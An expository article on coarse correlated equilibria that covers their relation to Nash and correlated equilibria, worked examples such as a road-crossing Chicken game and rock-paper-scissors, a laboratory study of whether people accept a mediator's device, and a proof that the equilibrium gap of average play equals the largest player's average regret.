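# Coarse correlated equilibria and the conversion of average regret into approximate equilibrium

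## Games, joint distributions and regret

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the combined choices of all players from which no player gains, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action. This condition is weaker than that of Nash equilibrium, and players can meet it without trying to. A player's regret is the shortfall between what they earned and what the best single action would have earned against the others' play. If players repeat the same game and each has low average regret, the frequencies of their combined choices are close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the smaller the average regret, the closer the approximation.

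Economists have a new reason to study regret, because many players in real markets are now programs. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) points to sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Amazon who leave their decisions to algorithms. He suggests that economists could assume low regret when studying such players, much as they assumed rationality when studying human ones.

### Games and mixed strategies

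A normal-form game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. Let n be the number of players and m the largest number of actions available to any player. We can assume without loss of generality that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, because shifting and rescaling a player's payoffs does not change how that player's actions compare.

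Two drivers approach a crossing from different roads, and each can go or stop. In each cell of the table, driver 1's payoff comes first.

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.25 |
| **Driver 1 stops** | 0.25, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |

If both drivers go, they crash. If one goes and the other stops, the one who goes loses no time and the one who stops waits for the whole queue to pass. If both stop, they wave each other through with a small delay. Game theorists call a game with this ordering of payoffs Chicken.

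A profile is a list of choices, one per player. It is pure if each player picks a single action, as in (Go, Stop), and mixed if each picks a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their own actions. A player's expected payoff under a mixed profile is the average of their payoffs in the table, weighted by each cell's probability. If both drivers toss a fair coin, each cell has probability 1/4 and driver 1 expects (0 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.75)/4 = 0.5. We write uᵢ(x) for player i's expected payoff under a profile x, and x₋ᵢ for the other players' choices.

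### Coins and traffic lights

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every pure profile. For the crossing, these are four numbers that add up to 1. The coin-tossing drivers randomise independently, so the probability of each cell is the probability of driver 1's action times the probability of driver 2's. A joint distribution of this form is called a product distribution.

Now suppose a traffic light at the crossing shows green to driver 1 and red to driver 2 half the time, and the reverse otherwise. If both drivers obey, (Go, Stop) and (Stop, Go) each have probability 1/2 and the remaining cells have probability 0. An observer who watched only one road could not tell the light from the coins, because each driver goes half the time in both cases. The two cases differ only in how the drivers' choices are correlated. No pair of independent strategies could produce the light's joint distribution,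 because two drivers who each went half the time independently would crash with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and under the light that probability is 0. Each driver's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

### Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a mixed profile x in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone:

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(a′, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action a′ of that player.

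Checking single actions is enough, because a mixed deviation earns a weighted average of what the single actions earn. The crossing has three Nash equilibria. Two are pure, (Go, Stop) and (Stop, Go), and in the third both drivers toss a coin. Against a driver who goes half the time, going and stopping both earn 0.5, so neither driver can gain by deviating. Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium, but every finite game has at least one in mixed strategies, which Farina (2024) derives from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in *Setting and equilibria*.

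Nash's definition has independent randomisation built into it. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, dropped that requirement. The usual way to picture the resulting correlated equilibrium involves a mediator. The mediator draws a pure profile from a joint distribution μ that everybody knows, and privately recommends to each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow the recommendation, given that the others follow theirs:

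Σ μ(a, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0 for every player i and all actions a and a′ of that player,

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. In words: take only the draws in which player i hears "play a". Over those draws, switching to a′ brings no gain on average.

The traffic light passes this test. A driver who sees green knows that the other sees red, and earns 1 by going and 0.75 by stopping. A driver who sees red earns 0.25 by stopping and 0 by going. But the light only alternates between the two pure Nash equilibria, and correlation can achieve more. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a retrospective that reuses Aumann's title, describes the device from one of his original examples. It draws A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. Player 1 learns only whether the draw was A, and player 2 learns only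 whether it was C. At the crossing, driver 1 could go only on A and driver 2 only on C, so that both stop on B.

| | Independent coins | Traffic light | Aumann's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Go | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Go, Stop | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Stop, Go | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Stop, Stop | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Expected payoff to each driver | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.667 |

If driver 1 learns that the draw was not A, B and C are equally likely. Stopping then earns an average of (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5 and going earns (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so driver 1 gains nothing by disobeying. If the draw is A, driver 2 is certain to stop, so driver 1 does better by going. The same reasoning holds for driver 2. Each driver's expected payoff is 2/3, while no mixture of the three Nash equilibria can give both of them more than 0.625. The secrecy is essential because if both drivers could see that the draw was B, each would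 know that the other was about to stop, and each would go.

Hart and Mas-Colell note in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* that the Nash equilibria are the correlated equilibria whose joint distribution is a product. Every game with a Nash equilibrium therefore has at least one correlated equilibrium, and usually many more.

### Repeated play and external regret

So far the drivers have met once. Let them meet T times, and let xᵗ be the mixed profile that they play in round t. Player i's external regret, or simply regret, is the total payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the total payoff that the player obtained:

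Regᵢ(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uᵢ(a, xᵗ₋ᵢ) − Σₜ uᵢ(xᵗ),

where a ranges over player i's actions and t runs from 1 to T. Dividing by T gives the average regret.

Here is driver 1's regret over three rounds of the crossing game.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 2's action | Go | Stop | Stop | |
| Driver 1's action | Go | Stop | Go | |
| Driver 1's payoff | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
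| Payoff from always going | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff from always stopping | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The best fixed action was to go, which would have earned a total of 2. Driver 1 got 1.75, so the regret is 0.25 and the average regret is about 0.083.

Regret can also be negative. If driver 1 had stopped in the first round and gone in the other two, the total would have been 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25 and the regret −0.25. A player who changes actions at the right moments can beat every fixed action, because the benchmark uses the same action in every round. Some authors hide negative values by cutting regret off at zero, as Hart and Mas-Colell do with their own regret measures.

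Regret compares a player's payoff with what the player would have received by acting differently against the same sequence of opponents' moves. It does not measure what a different policy would really have earned, because the opponents might have responded to that policy. Driver 2, for example, might well have behaved differently on meeting someone who never stopped.

In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour motivate comparing a player with the best single fixed action by noting that someone who sells a sophisticated decision-making program does not want the client to show later that a simple policy would have done much better. They also prove that no player can guarantee coming close to the most ambitious benchmark, the best sequence of actions in hindsight. Suppose that in each round the action to which the player gives the lowest probability earns 1 and all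 the others earn 0. With m actions, that lowest probability is at most 1/m, so the player expects to earn at most T/m over T rounds, while the best sequence earns T. The gap is at least T(1 − 1/m), so it grows in proportion to the length of play whatever the player does.

A player who never randomises cannot meet even this modest standard, as Hartline shows with a short argument. An adversary can work out a deterministic rule's next action in advance and give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The player's total payoff is then 0. Some action was chosen in at most half of the T rounds, and always playing it would have given a total payoff of at least T/2. The average regret is therefore at least 1/2, however long the game lasts. Mixed strategies avoid this problem because an adversary who knows the probabilities still cannot predict which action will be drawn.

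Under full-information feedback, a player sees after each round the expected payoff that each of their actions would have had. In self-play, every player runs the prescribed learning rule, as opposed to one player running it against an arbitrary opponent. A learning rule is uncoupled if it does not use the other players' payoff functions.

O-notation describes how fast a quantity grows or shrinks. A quantity is O(√T) if, for all large T, it stays below some constant times √T. A regret of O(√T) means an average regret of O(1/√T), which shrinks to zero as T grows. The notation does not specify the constant, which could be 2 or 2,000.

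### How regret met correlation

The study of regret and the study of correlated equilibrium developed separately. The statistician James Hannan published the founding result on regret in 1957. As Hart and Mas-Colell restate it, a player has a procedure that keeps average regret from staying above zero in the long run, no matter what the other players do. Hannan's procedure was to play a smoothed best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions.

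Hardly anyone noticed Hannan's result, which Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, attribute partly to the paper's cryptic style and notation. Computer scientists working on online learning, the problem of making decisions one at a time as data arrive, rediscovered the result in the 1990s. By then others had been reinventing it, including Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, whose 1993 method for choosing between forecasters was, according to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, an unrecognised Hannan strategy.

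Aumann's main subject in 1974, according to Forges and Ray, was what happens when players base their choices on events whose odds they disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Correlation under agreed odds was a special case, and the name "correlated equilibrium" comes from a paper that Rosenthal published the same year. In 1978 Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial loosened the idea. They had found a class of games in which correlated equilibria cannot improve on Nash payoffs, and they let players choose between committing in advance to the device's choice of move and picking an action themselves. This is the coarse correlated equilibrium, though they did not name it. Other authors called it "weak correlated equilibrium" or, after its rediscovery in the study of regret, the "Hannan set". The word "coarse" appeared in a 2004 book by H. Peyton Young.

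The two lines joined in the 1990s. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, whose first draft dates from May 1992, considered players who forecast each other's moves and play a best reply to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that when a player forecasts a 30% chance of some action, the opponent chooses it about 30% of the time in the long run. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of their action profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria. Foster and Vohra also showed that for almost every game, any correlated equilibrium can be reached in the limit by some pair of calibrated forecasting rules. Calibration alone therefore does not guarantee that play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

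Hart and Mas-Colell reached the same set in 2000 with a rule that involves no forecasting. Each player calculates how much more they would have earned by playing each alternative every time they had played their most recent action. They switch to each better alternative with a probability proportional to that gain, and otherwise repeat the action. The rule is uncoupled, since a player needs only the history of play and their own payoffs. It uses a finer measure than external regret, with a separate number for every pair of actions. Minimizing external regret alone leads to the larger, coarse set, a result for which Hartline cites Young's book.

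None of these procedures involves a mediator, so Hart and Mas-Colell attribute the correlation to the players' shared history. All players observe the same history and adjust to it, so it can coordinate their choices as the traffic light does, and there is little reason to expect those choices to end up independent.

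## What a coarse correlated equilibrium is

### The inequality and the CCE gap

Let μ be a joint distribution over a game's pure profiles, and write uᵢ(μ) for what player i expects when all players act out the profile that μ draws. Now suppose that player i ignores the draw and always plays one fixed action a′, while the others still act it out. Player i then expects

uᵢ(a′, μ₋ᵢ) = Σ μ(a, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ),

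where the sum runs over every action a of player i and every combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. The symbol μ₋ᵢ stands for the distribution of the others' actions alone. If there are three or more players, these actions can still be correlated with one another.

The distribution μ is a coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE, if

uᵢ(μ) ≥ uᵢ(a′, μ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action a′ of that player.

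The CCE gap is the largest gain that any player could make from a fixed action:

gap(μ) = max over i and a′ of [uᵢ(a′, μ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(μ)].

An exact CCE has a gap of zero or less, and an ε-CCE has a gap of at most ε. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a 0.01-CCE is a distribution from which no player could gain more than a hundredth of the payoff range by switching to a fixed action.

Suppose the traffic light at the crossing sometimes shows red on both roads. Otherwise it shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get the green. The table gives a driver's expected payoff from obeying the light and from each fixed action, if the other driver obeys.

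| Chance of red on both roads | Obeying | Always going | Always stopping | CCE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With no chance of a double red, this is the plain traffic light, and with a 1/3 chance of one, it is Aumann's device. More double reds would make both drivers better off if they obeyed, but a driver who knew that the other usually stopped would do better to go every time. When the chance is 1/2, the light is no longer an exact CCE, but it is still a 0.0625-CCE.

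The plain light has a negative gap, so a driver who gives it up for any fixed action does strictly worse. A negative gap is possible only with correlation. Under a product distribution, a player's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs from their fixed actions, so at least one fixed action does no worse than the average and the gap is at least zero.

### Committing before the draw

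The mediator from the definition of correlated equilibrium (CE) can also illustrate the coarse version if each player decides whether to commit before the draw, knowing only the distribution μ, rather than after hearing a recommendation. If a player commits, the mediator plays that player's part of the drawn profile; otherwise, the player chooses an action without learning anything about the draw.

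Forges and Ray describe this as an extended game in which each player can either commit to the device or pick one of their ordinary actions. The distribution μ is a CCE exactly when everybody committing is a Nash equilibrium of the extended game. If all players except i commit, the device plays their actions for them, with distribution μ₋ᵢ. Player i's expected payoff from playing a′ instead of committing is then uᵢ(a′, μ₋ᵢ), which is the right-hand side of the defining inequality.

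The commitment has to be binding. A player who refuses a coarse device gives up all its recommendations, including the good ones. A player who could see the recommendation and then back out would have the larger set of deviations allowed in a CE, and could disobey the recommendations worth disobeying and follow the rest.

### How the three kinds of equilibrium nest

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE. For the first inclusion, let x be a Nash equilibrium and let μ be its product distribution. Since the others randomise independently of player i, hearing "play a" tells player i nothing about them. The CE condition for switching from a to a′ becomes

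xᵢ(a) · [uᵢ(a′, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where xᵢ(a) is the probability that player i gives to action a. If that probability is zero, the condition holds trivially. If it is positive, then a must be a best reply to x₋ᵢ, because otherwise player i could gain by moving its probability to a better action, and x would not be a Nash equilibrium. The bracket is then zero or negative.

The second inclusion follows from summing inequalities in the definition of a CE, which has one for each recommended action a and each alternative a′. For a fixed a′, summing over all a gives uᵢ(a′, μ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(μ) ≤ 0, which is the CCE condition for a′. So if a player never gains by replacing any single recommendation with a′, the player does not gain by replacing all of them with a′.

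Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and therefore a CCE. This argument uses a fixed-point theorem, which is not needed. Forges and Ray note that Hart and Schmeidler (1989) and Nau and McCardle (1990) gave elementary proofs that a CE exists, using the duality of linear inequalities. Since every CE is a CCE, a CCE exists too.

Conversely, a CCE that is a product distribution is a Nash equilibrium, because the two definitions impose the same inequality on product distributions. A CCE that is not a Nash equilibrium therefore always involves correlation between the players' actions.

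The CCE conditions are linear in the probabilities μ assigns, so the set of CCEs is convex. Suppose μ and ν are CCEs, and the mediator uses μ with probability λ and ν otherwise, without revealing which. Each side of every CCE inequality is then the same weighted average of its values under μ and ν, so the inequality still holds. The same reasoning shows that the CCE gap of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the gaps of its parts. The set of Nash equilibria is not convex in general. For example, the traffic light is an even mixture of two Nash equilibria but is not a Nash equilibrium.

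With n players and m actions each, a CCE must satisfy nm linear inequalities and a CE must satisfy nm(m − 1), besides having non-negative probabilities that add up to 1. We can therefore find a CCE by solving a linear program, although the program has a variable for every pure profile.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Forges and Ray point out that the two sets coincide in any game where every player has two actions, so the crossing cannot serve as an example in which the coarse set is larger. As in the proof of the second inclusion, the coarse condition for an action a′ is the sum of the CE conditions for switching to a′ from each other action. If a player's only actions are a and a′, that sum has one term, so the coarse condition for a′ is the same inequality as the CE condition for a and a′. With three actions, the sum has two terms, and a loss from switching after one recommendation can offset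 a gain from switching after the other.

Rock-paper-scissors has three actions. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator draws (Rock, Rock), (Paper, Paper) or (Scissors, Scissors) with probability 1/3 each. The players always tie, so both earn 0. A player who refuses to use the mediator faces an opponent who plays each action a third of the time. Any fixed action then wins, loses and ties equally often, so it earns 0 on average. Nobody gains by refusing, so the distribution is a CCE with a gap of 0.

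This distribution is far from a CE. A player who hears "Rock" knows that the opponent will also play Rock, and can earn 1 by playing Paper instead. The same reasoning applies to the other two recommendations, so either player can always win by deviating alone. But always playing Paper gains 1 when the recommendation is Rock, loses 1 when it is Scissors and changes nothing when it is Paper, so the gain and the loss cancel in the sum used by the coarse condition.

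So a CCE may call for play that either player would abandon at once if they could see their own part of the draw. When two players always tie in this way, either could win every round by reacting to the pattern, but neither could gain by settling on one move.

### Improving on Nash payoffs

The players of rock-paper-scissors gain nothing from this coordination, because one player's win is the other's loss. In other games, weaker conditions can allow distributions that are better for everybody. Moulin and Vial (1978) loosened Aumann's definition in *Strategically zero-sum games* to find such distributions. Strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which a large class of correlation schemes, including Aumann's, cannot improve on any completely mixed Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which every player gives every action a positive probability.

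Their best-known example, which Forges and Ray reproduce, has a pure Nash equilibrium instead.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Player 1 always does better with A than with C, and player 2 always does better with X than with Y. Once C and Y are removed, A is always better than B, and X is always better than Z. This leaves (A, X), where both players earn 3. No CE can do better, because a player told to play C or Y would disobey, so a CE never recommends those actions. For the same reason, it then never recommends B or Z.

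If a mediator draws (A, X), (B, Y) or (C, Z) with probability 1/3 each and both players commit, each expects (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. If only player 1 refuses, player 2's action is equally likely to be X, Y or Z, so player 1 expects 8/3 from A, 8/3 from B and 1 from C. Likewise, if only player 2 refuses, player 2 expects 8/3 from X, 8/3 from Z and 1 from Y. The mediator's distribution is therefore a CCE with a gap of 8/3 − 4 = −4/3, and each player's expected payoff is a third higher than in the Nash equilibrium.

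When player 1 is told to play C and player 2 plays Z, player 1 would do better with A, earning 4 instead of 2. But if player 1 rejects the device in order to play A, they must also play A when player 2 plays Y, and then they earn 1 instead of 7. The device is a coarse correlated equilibrium because the players cannot deviate in one case without deviating in the other. It also makes them play C and Y, which no player would choose whatever they believed about the other. The later discussion of behaviour covers the consequences of allowing such actions.

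The same thing happens in some standard economic models. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, studied symmetric two-player games in which payoffs are quadratic functions of the amounts that the players choose, such as a duopoly where two firms choose how much to produce and a game where two people contribute to a public good. In these games a CCE can give strictly higher payoffs than the Nash equilibrium, while a CE cannot. The highest total payoff of any CCE can be achieved by randomizing over only two pure profiles.

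Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Abatement Levels and Welfare by Coarse Correlation in an Environmental Game*, worked out a numerical case with the same method. Two countries choose how much pollution to abate, q₁ and q₂. Both benefit from the total q = q₁ + q₂, and each bears the cost of its own effort. Country i's payoff is

q − 2q² − qᵢ².

In the Nash equilibrium each country abates 0.1 and earns 0.11, for a total of 0.22. With an enforceable treaty, the countries could together earn at most 2/9, or about 0.2222.

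No CE improves on the Nash total. The game has a potential, which is a single function whose change matches the change in a country's own payoff whenever that country alone alters its choice:

P = q − 2q² − q₁² − q₂².

This function is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, which is the Nash equilibrium. If a mediator's recommendations form a CE, each country finds its recommendation optimal. So on average over the draws with that recommendation, P does not rise if the country moves slightly up, or slightly down where that is possible. Because P is concave, the height of the peak above any point is at most the slope of P in each country's action times the change in that action needed to reach the peak, summed over the two countries. Averaged over all draws, this bound is zero or less, so every draw must be at the peak. Neyman proved the general theorem for smooth concave potentials in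 1997.

This argument does not apply to a CCE, because a country that commits never learns its recommendation. In the CCE with the highest total payoff, a coin toss decides which country abates (11 + √3)/104, about 0.122, and which abates (11 − √3)/104, about 0.089. Each country's expected payoff is about 0.1106. A country that refuses to commit does best by abating 5/52, which gives it exactly the same expected payoff, so the gap is 0.

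Without the coin, the countries could agree to abate the average amount, 11/104, each. Both would earn 0.11085, slightly more than with the coin, but a country that broke the agreement could earn 0.11113. Tossing the coin leaves the total unchanged, so a country that commits loses only 0.00028, from the variation in its own abatement. A country that refuses cannot predict its partner's abatement, so the total becomes uncertain. Because the term −2q² has twice the weight of −qᵢ², the refusing country loses about twice as much, 0.00055, which is just enough to remove the temptation to refuse.

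This also explains why the general result depends on whether b exceeds c. With payoffs aq − bq² − cqᵢ², the coin reduces a country's expected payoff in proportion to b if it refuses and in proportion to c if it commits. Dokka and colleagues prove that the Nash equilibrium is the only CCE if b is no larger than c, and that otherwise some CCE improves on it.

In the numerical case, the total payoff rises by only 0.5%, from 0.22 to 23/104 (about 0.2212). The Nash payoff was already within 1% of the treaty payoff, and the coin closes about half of that gap. The coin also raises total abatement by 5.7%. A mediator who cared only about abatement could raise it by 53% with a different CCE, but the countries' total payoff would then fall about 35% below the Nash level. CCEs can therefore be better or worse for the players than a Nash equilibrium, and the definition gives no reason to expect the better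 ones.

### Would people commit?

Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash versus coarse correlation*, tested in the laboratory whether people would accept a mediator's device that pays them more than the Nash equilibrium. They believed this was the first such test. They used the Moulin–Vial game above, with each 7 replaced by a 5. The Nash equilibrium still pays 3, and the device that draws (A, X), (B, Y) or (C, Z) with equal probability pays 10/3 on average. A player who refuses the device while the other commits to it can expect at most 8/3.

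The 264 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Lancaster University, each took part in one of seven treatments of 20 rounds. Subjects earned £1 a point in two randomly chosen rounds. In the main treatment, each subject saw the device and decided whether to let the computer choose for them. If only one member of a pair accepted, the computer played that subject's part and the other chose freely. Subjects who refused picked their action without knowing what their partner had decided.

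Two variants of this treatment tested whether the result depended on the set-up. In one, subjects kept the same partner throughout, so that unequal payoffs could even out. In the other, they played four games with the same structure but different payoffs.

| | Subjects | Both accepted | Both refused | Nash outcome when both refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partner each round | 48 | 6.5% | 63.5% | 78% |
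| Same partner throughout | 24 | 9.2% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Four different games | 24 | 4.6% | 62.5% | 84.6% |

Hardly any pairs accepted the device, and in the main treatment acceptance fell over time. Most pairs played the Nash equilibrium instead. Subjects who played the game without the device reached the Nash outcome 90.2% of the time, so they understood the game well enough.

In another treatment, the computer drew from the same distribution but gave each subject a private recommendation that they could ignore, as in a CE. Pairs played (A, X) in 145 of the 163 cases where the computer recommended it, and in 212 of the 317 cases where it recommended something else. This is roughly what theory predicts, since (A, X) is the only CE. In an earlier experiment on a Chicken game by Duffy and Feltovich, which Forges and Ray cite, subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that came from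 a CE and 53% of those that did not.

Georgalos and colleagues tested whether the subjects refused because they disliked gambling for an average of £3.33 when they could have £3 for certain. When subjects chose between a sure £3 and a lottery over £2, £3 and £5, with no game involved, they took the lottery 70.9% of the time. In a second version, the choice also affected a partner. Subjects could choose £3 each or a lottery with three equally likely outcomes: £3 each, £5 for the subject and £2 for the partner, or the reverse. They took this lottery 66% of the time. Neither risk nor unequal payoffs deterred most subjects, so it is hard to attribute the refusals to either.

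The lotteries lack the device's risk of accepting alone. In the paired version, the computer carried out one partner's choice for both, so nobody could accept alone. In the game, accepting alone lowers a player's expected payoff if anyone who refuses plays A or X.

| | Player 2 accepts | Player 2 refuses and plays X |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts** | 10/3, 10/3 | 5/3, 8/3 |
| **Player 1 refuses and plays A** | 8/3, 5/3 | 3, 3 |

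Accepting and refusing are both equilibria of this smaller game. A player who wrongly expects the partner to accept loses 4/3, while one who wrongly expects the partner to refuse loses only 2/3. Refusing therefore carries less risk, and game theorists call it the risk-dominant equilibrium. Georgalos and colleagues favour this explanation, and their data support it. Accepting is worthwhile only if the partner accepts with a probability of at least 2/3, and subjects in the main treatment accepted 22% of the time, so refusing was the right decision.

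The mediator story therefore needs the further assumption that each player expects the others to accept. The CCE inequality does not justify this expectation, because it only compares accepting with refusing when everyone else has accepted. CCE failed this test as a prediction that people will sign up to a mutually beneficial scheme. It can still describe a joint distribution, since whether the inequality holds does not depend on how the players came to act as they did.

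The evidence comes from one kind of device and a few dozen subjects per treatment. Subjects also had an attractive alternative to the device, an obvious Nash equilibrium with certain and equal payoffs. Georgalos and colleagues expect a coarse device to do better where the Nash equilibrium is random, and they give as an example a game that Moulin suggested.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
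| **B** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **C** | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |

In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and have an expected payoff of 5/3. A device that draws (A, X), (B, Y) or (C, Z) with equal probability always gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 2. This is a CCE, since any fixed action earns an average of 5/3 against it, but not a CE, because player 2 could gain 1 by disobeying any recommendation. A player who accepts the device while the other refuses and plays the Nash strategy also loses nothing, since every action has an expected payoff of 5/3 against that strategy.

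## Why average play with low regret is an approximate equilibrium

Most laboratory subjects refused a mediator's device, but players who meet repeatedly don't need one. If each player has low average regret, the record of their play is an approximate CCE, even if nobody intended it.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the players meet for T rounds and play the mixed profile xᵗ in round t. Let pᵗ be the joint distribution of their actions in that round. It gives a pure profile s the product of the probabilities with which the players choose their parts of s. Average play is the uniform mixture of these distributions:

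μ = (p¹ + p² + … + pᵀ) / T.

If the players only ever choose pure actions, μ(s) is the fraction of rounds in which they played s.

The CCE gap of average play equals the largest average regret among the players:

gap(μ) = maxᵢ Regᵢ(T) / T.

To prove this, take any player i and any fixed action a′. Player i's expected payoff under μ is the sum of μ(s) · uᵢ(s) over all pure profiles s. Each μ(s) is the average of the T numbers pᵗ(s), so we can add up round by round instead:

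uᵢ(μ) = (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(xᵗ).

A draw from μ therefore gives player i the same expected payoff as the player earned per round. We can treat the payoff from a′ in the same way. It is also a sum of μ(s) times a number that depends only on s, namely what player i earns when a′ replaces their own part of s. Hence

uᵢ(a′, μ₋ᵢ) = (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(a′, xᵗ₋ᵢ).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

uᵢ(a′, μ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(μ) = (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(a′, xᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵗ)].

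The left side is what player i would gain by refusing a mediator who draws from μ and playing a′ instead. The right side is the average amount by which a′ would have beaten player i's actual play. If we choose the a′ that maximizes both sides, the right side becomes Regᵢ(T)/T by the definition of regret. Taking the maximum over all players then turns the left side into the CCE gap, which completes the proof.

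Mehta, in *Incentives and Machine Learning*, proves that average play is an ε-CCE if every player's average regret is at most ε. This upper bound is the more common form of the result. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, writes the result as an equation, which also gives a lower bound. If some player's average regret is 0.1, average play has a gap of at least 0.1, so a different analysis of the same play can't reduce it below that.

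The proof only rearranges sums, so it holds whether the profiles came from learning rules, habit or a plan. Shuffling the rounds changes neither side of the equation. Players need not randomise independently within a round either, as long as we measure regret against the joint distribution they actually played.

Learning rules let each player keep regret low without anybody's help. Kesselheim (2020), in *Correlated Equilibria*, treats each player's opponents as an adversary who may choose any payoffs. A rule that keeps regret below R(T) against every such adversary also does so against opponents who are using learning rules themselves. If all players use such rules, average play is an R(T)/T-CCE, and no player needs to know the others' payoffs or even that they are learning.

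The argument also applies to each player separately. If one player abandons the rule and plays badly, that player's regret may grow, but the inequalities for the other players still hold to within R(T)/T.

### Four rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Two players play four rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 as before. Their moves are (Rock, Rock), (Paper, Paper), (Scissors, Scissors) and (Rock, Rock). The table applies to both players because their positions are identical.

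| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's action | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | |
| Payoff obtained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff from always Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff from always Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff from always Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Always playing Paper would have earned each player 1 more, so each player's regret is 1 and the average regret is 1/4. We can check the theorem by computing the gap directly. Average play gives probability 1/2 to (Rock, Rock) and 1/4 each to (Paper, Paper) and (Scissors, Scissors). A player who always plays Paper against it wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Each player's expected payoff under average play is 0, so the gap is 1/4.

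After three rounds the regret was 0, and average play was the exact CCE from the previous section, in which the players always tie. The fourth round raised the regret to 1. If the players continue the cycle, their regret is 0 after every third round and 1 otherwise, so the gap after T rounds is at most 1/T, which is a very fast rate even though neither player learns.

### The worst-off player sets the error

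Because the gap is a maximum over players, one player's regret can keep it large while the others do well. It is not enough for the regrets to have a small sum, since a negative regret can hide a positive one. The crossing game shows how. Suppose the drivers play these six rounds:

| Rounds | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 1's payoff per round | Driver 2's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stop | Go | 0.25 | 1 |
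| 2 | Stop | Stop | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Go | Stop | 1 | 0.25 |

Driver 1 earns 3.25 in total, while either fixed action would have earned 3, so driver 1's regret is −0.25. Driver 2 earns 4.75 and would have earned 5 by always going, so driver 2's regret is 0.25. The regrets sum to zero, but average play has a gap of 0.25/6, or about 0.042. If the drivers repeat these six rounds forever, then at the end of every block their regrets again sum to zero and the gap is still about 0.042.

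Regret can be negative, so one player's regret can be large even when the sum of all players' regrets is small. A proof of convergence to CCE therefore has to bound each player's regret individually. Bounds on the sum are useful for studying the players' total payoff, discussed later.

### Why the correlation has to stay in

It is tempting to summarise T rounds by giving each player's average strategy. This is shorter than a joint distribution, but in general it destroys the equilibrium. Consider two players who want to coordinate:

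| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players alternate between (A, A) and (B, B) for an even number of rounds. Average play gives each of these profiles probability 1/2, so each player's expected payoff is 1.5. A player who always played A would earn 2 half the time, or 1 on average, and one who always played B would average 0.5. Average play is therefore a CCE with a gap of −0.5.

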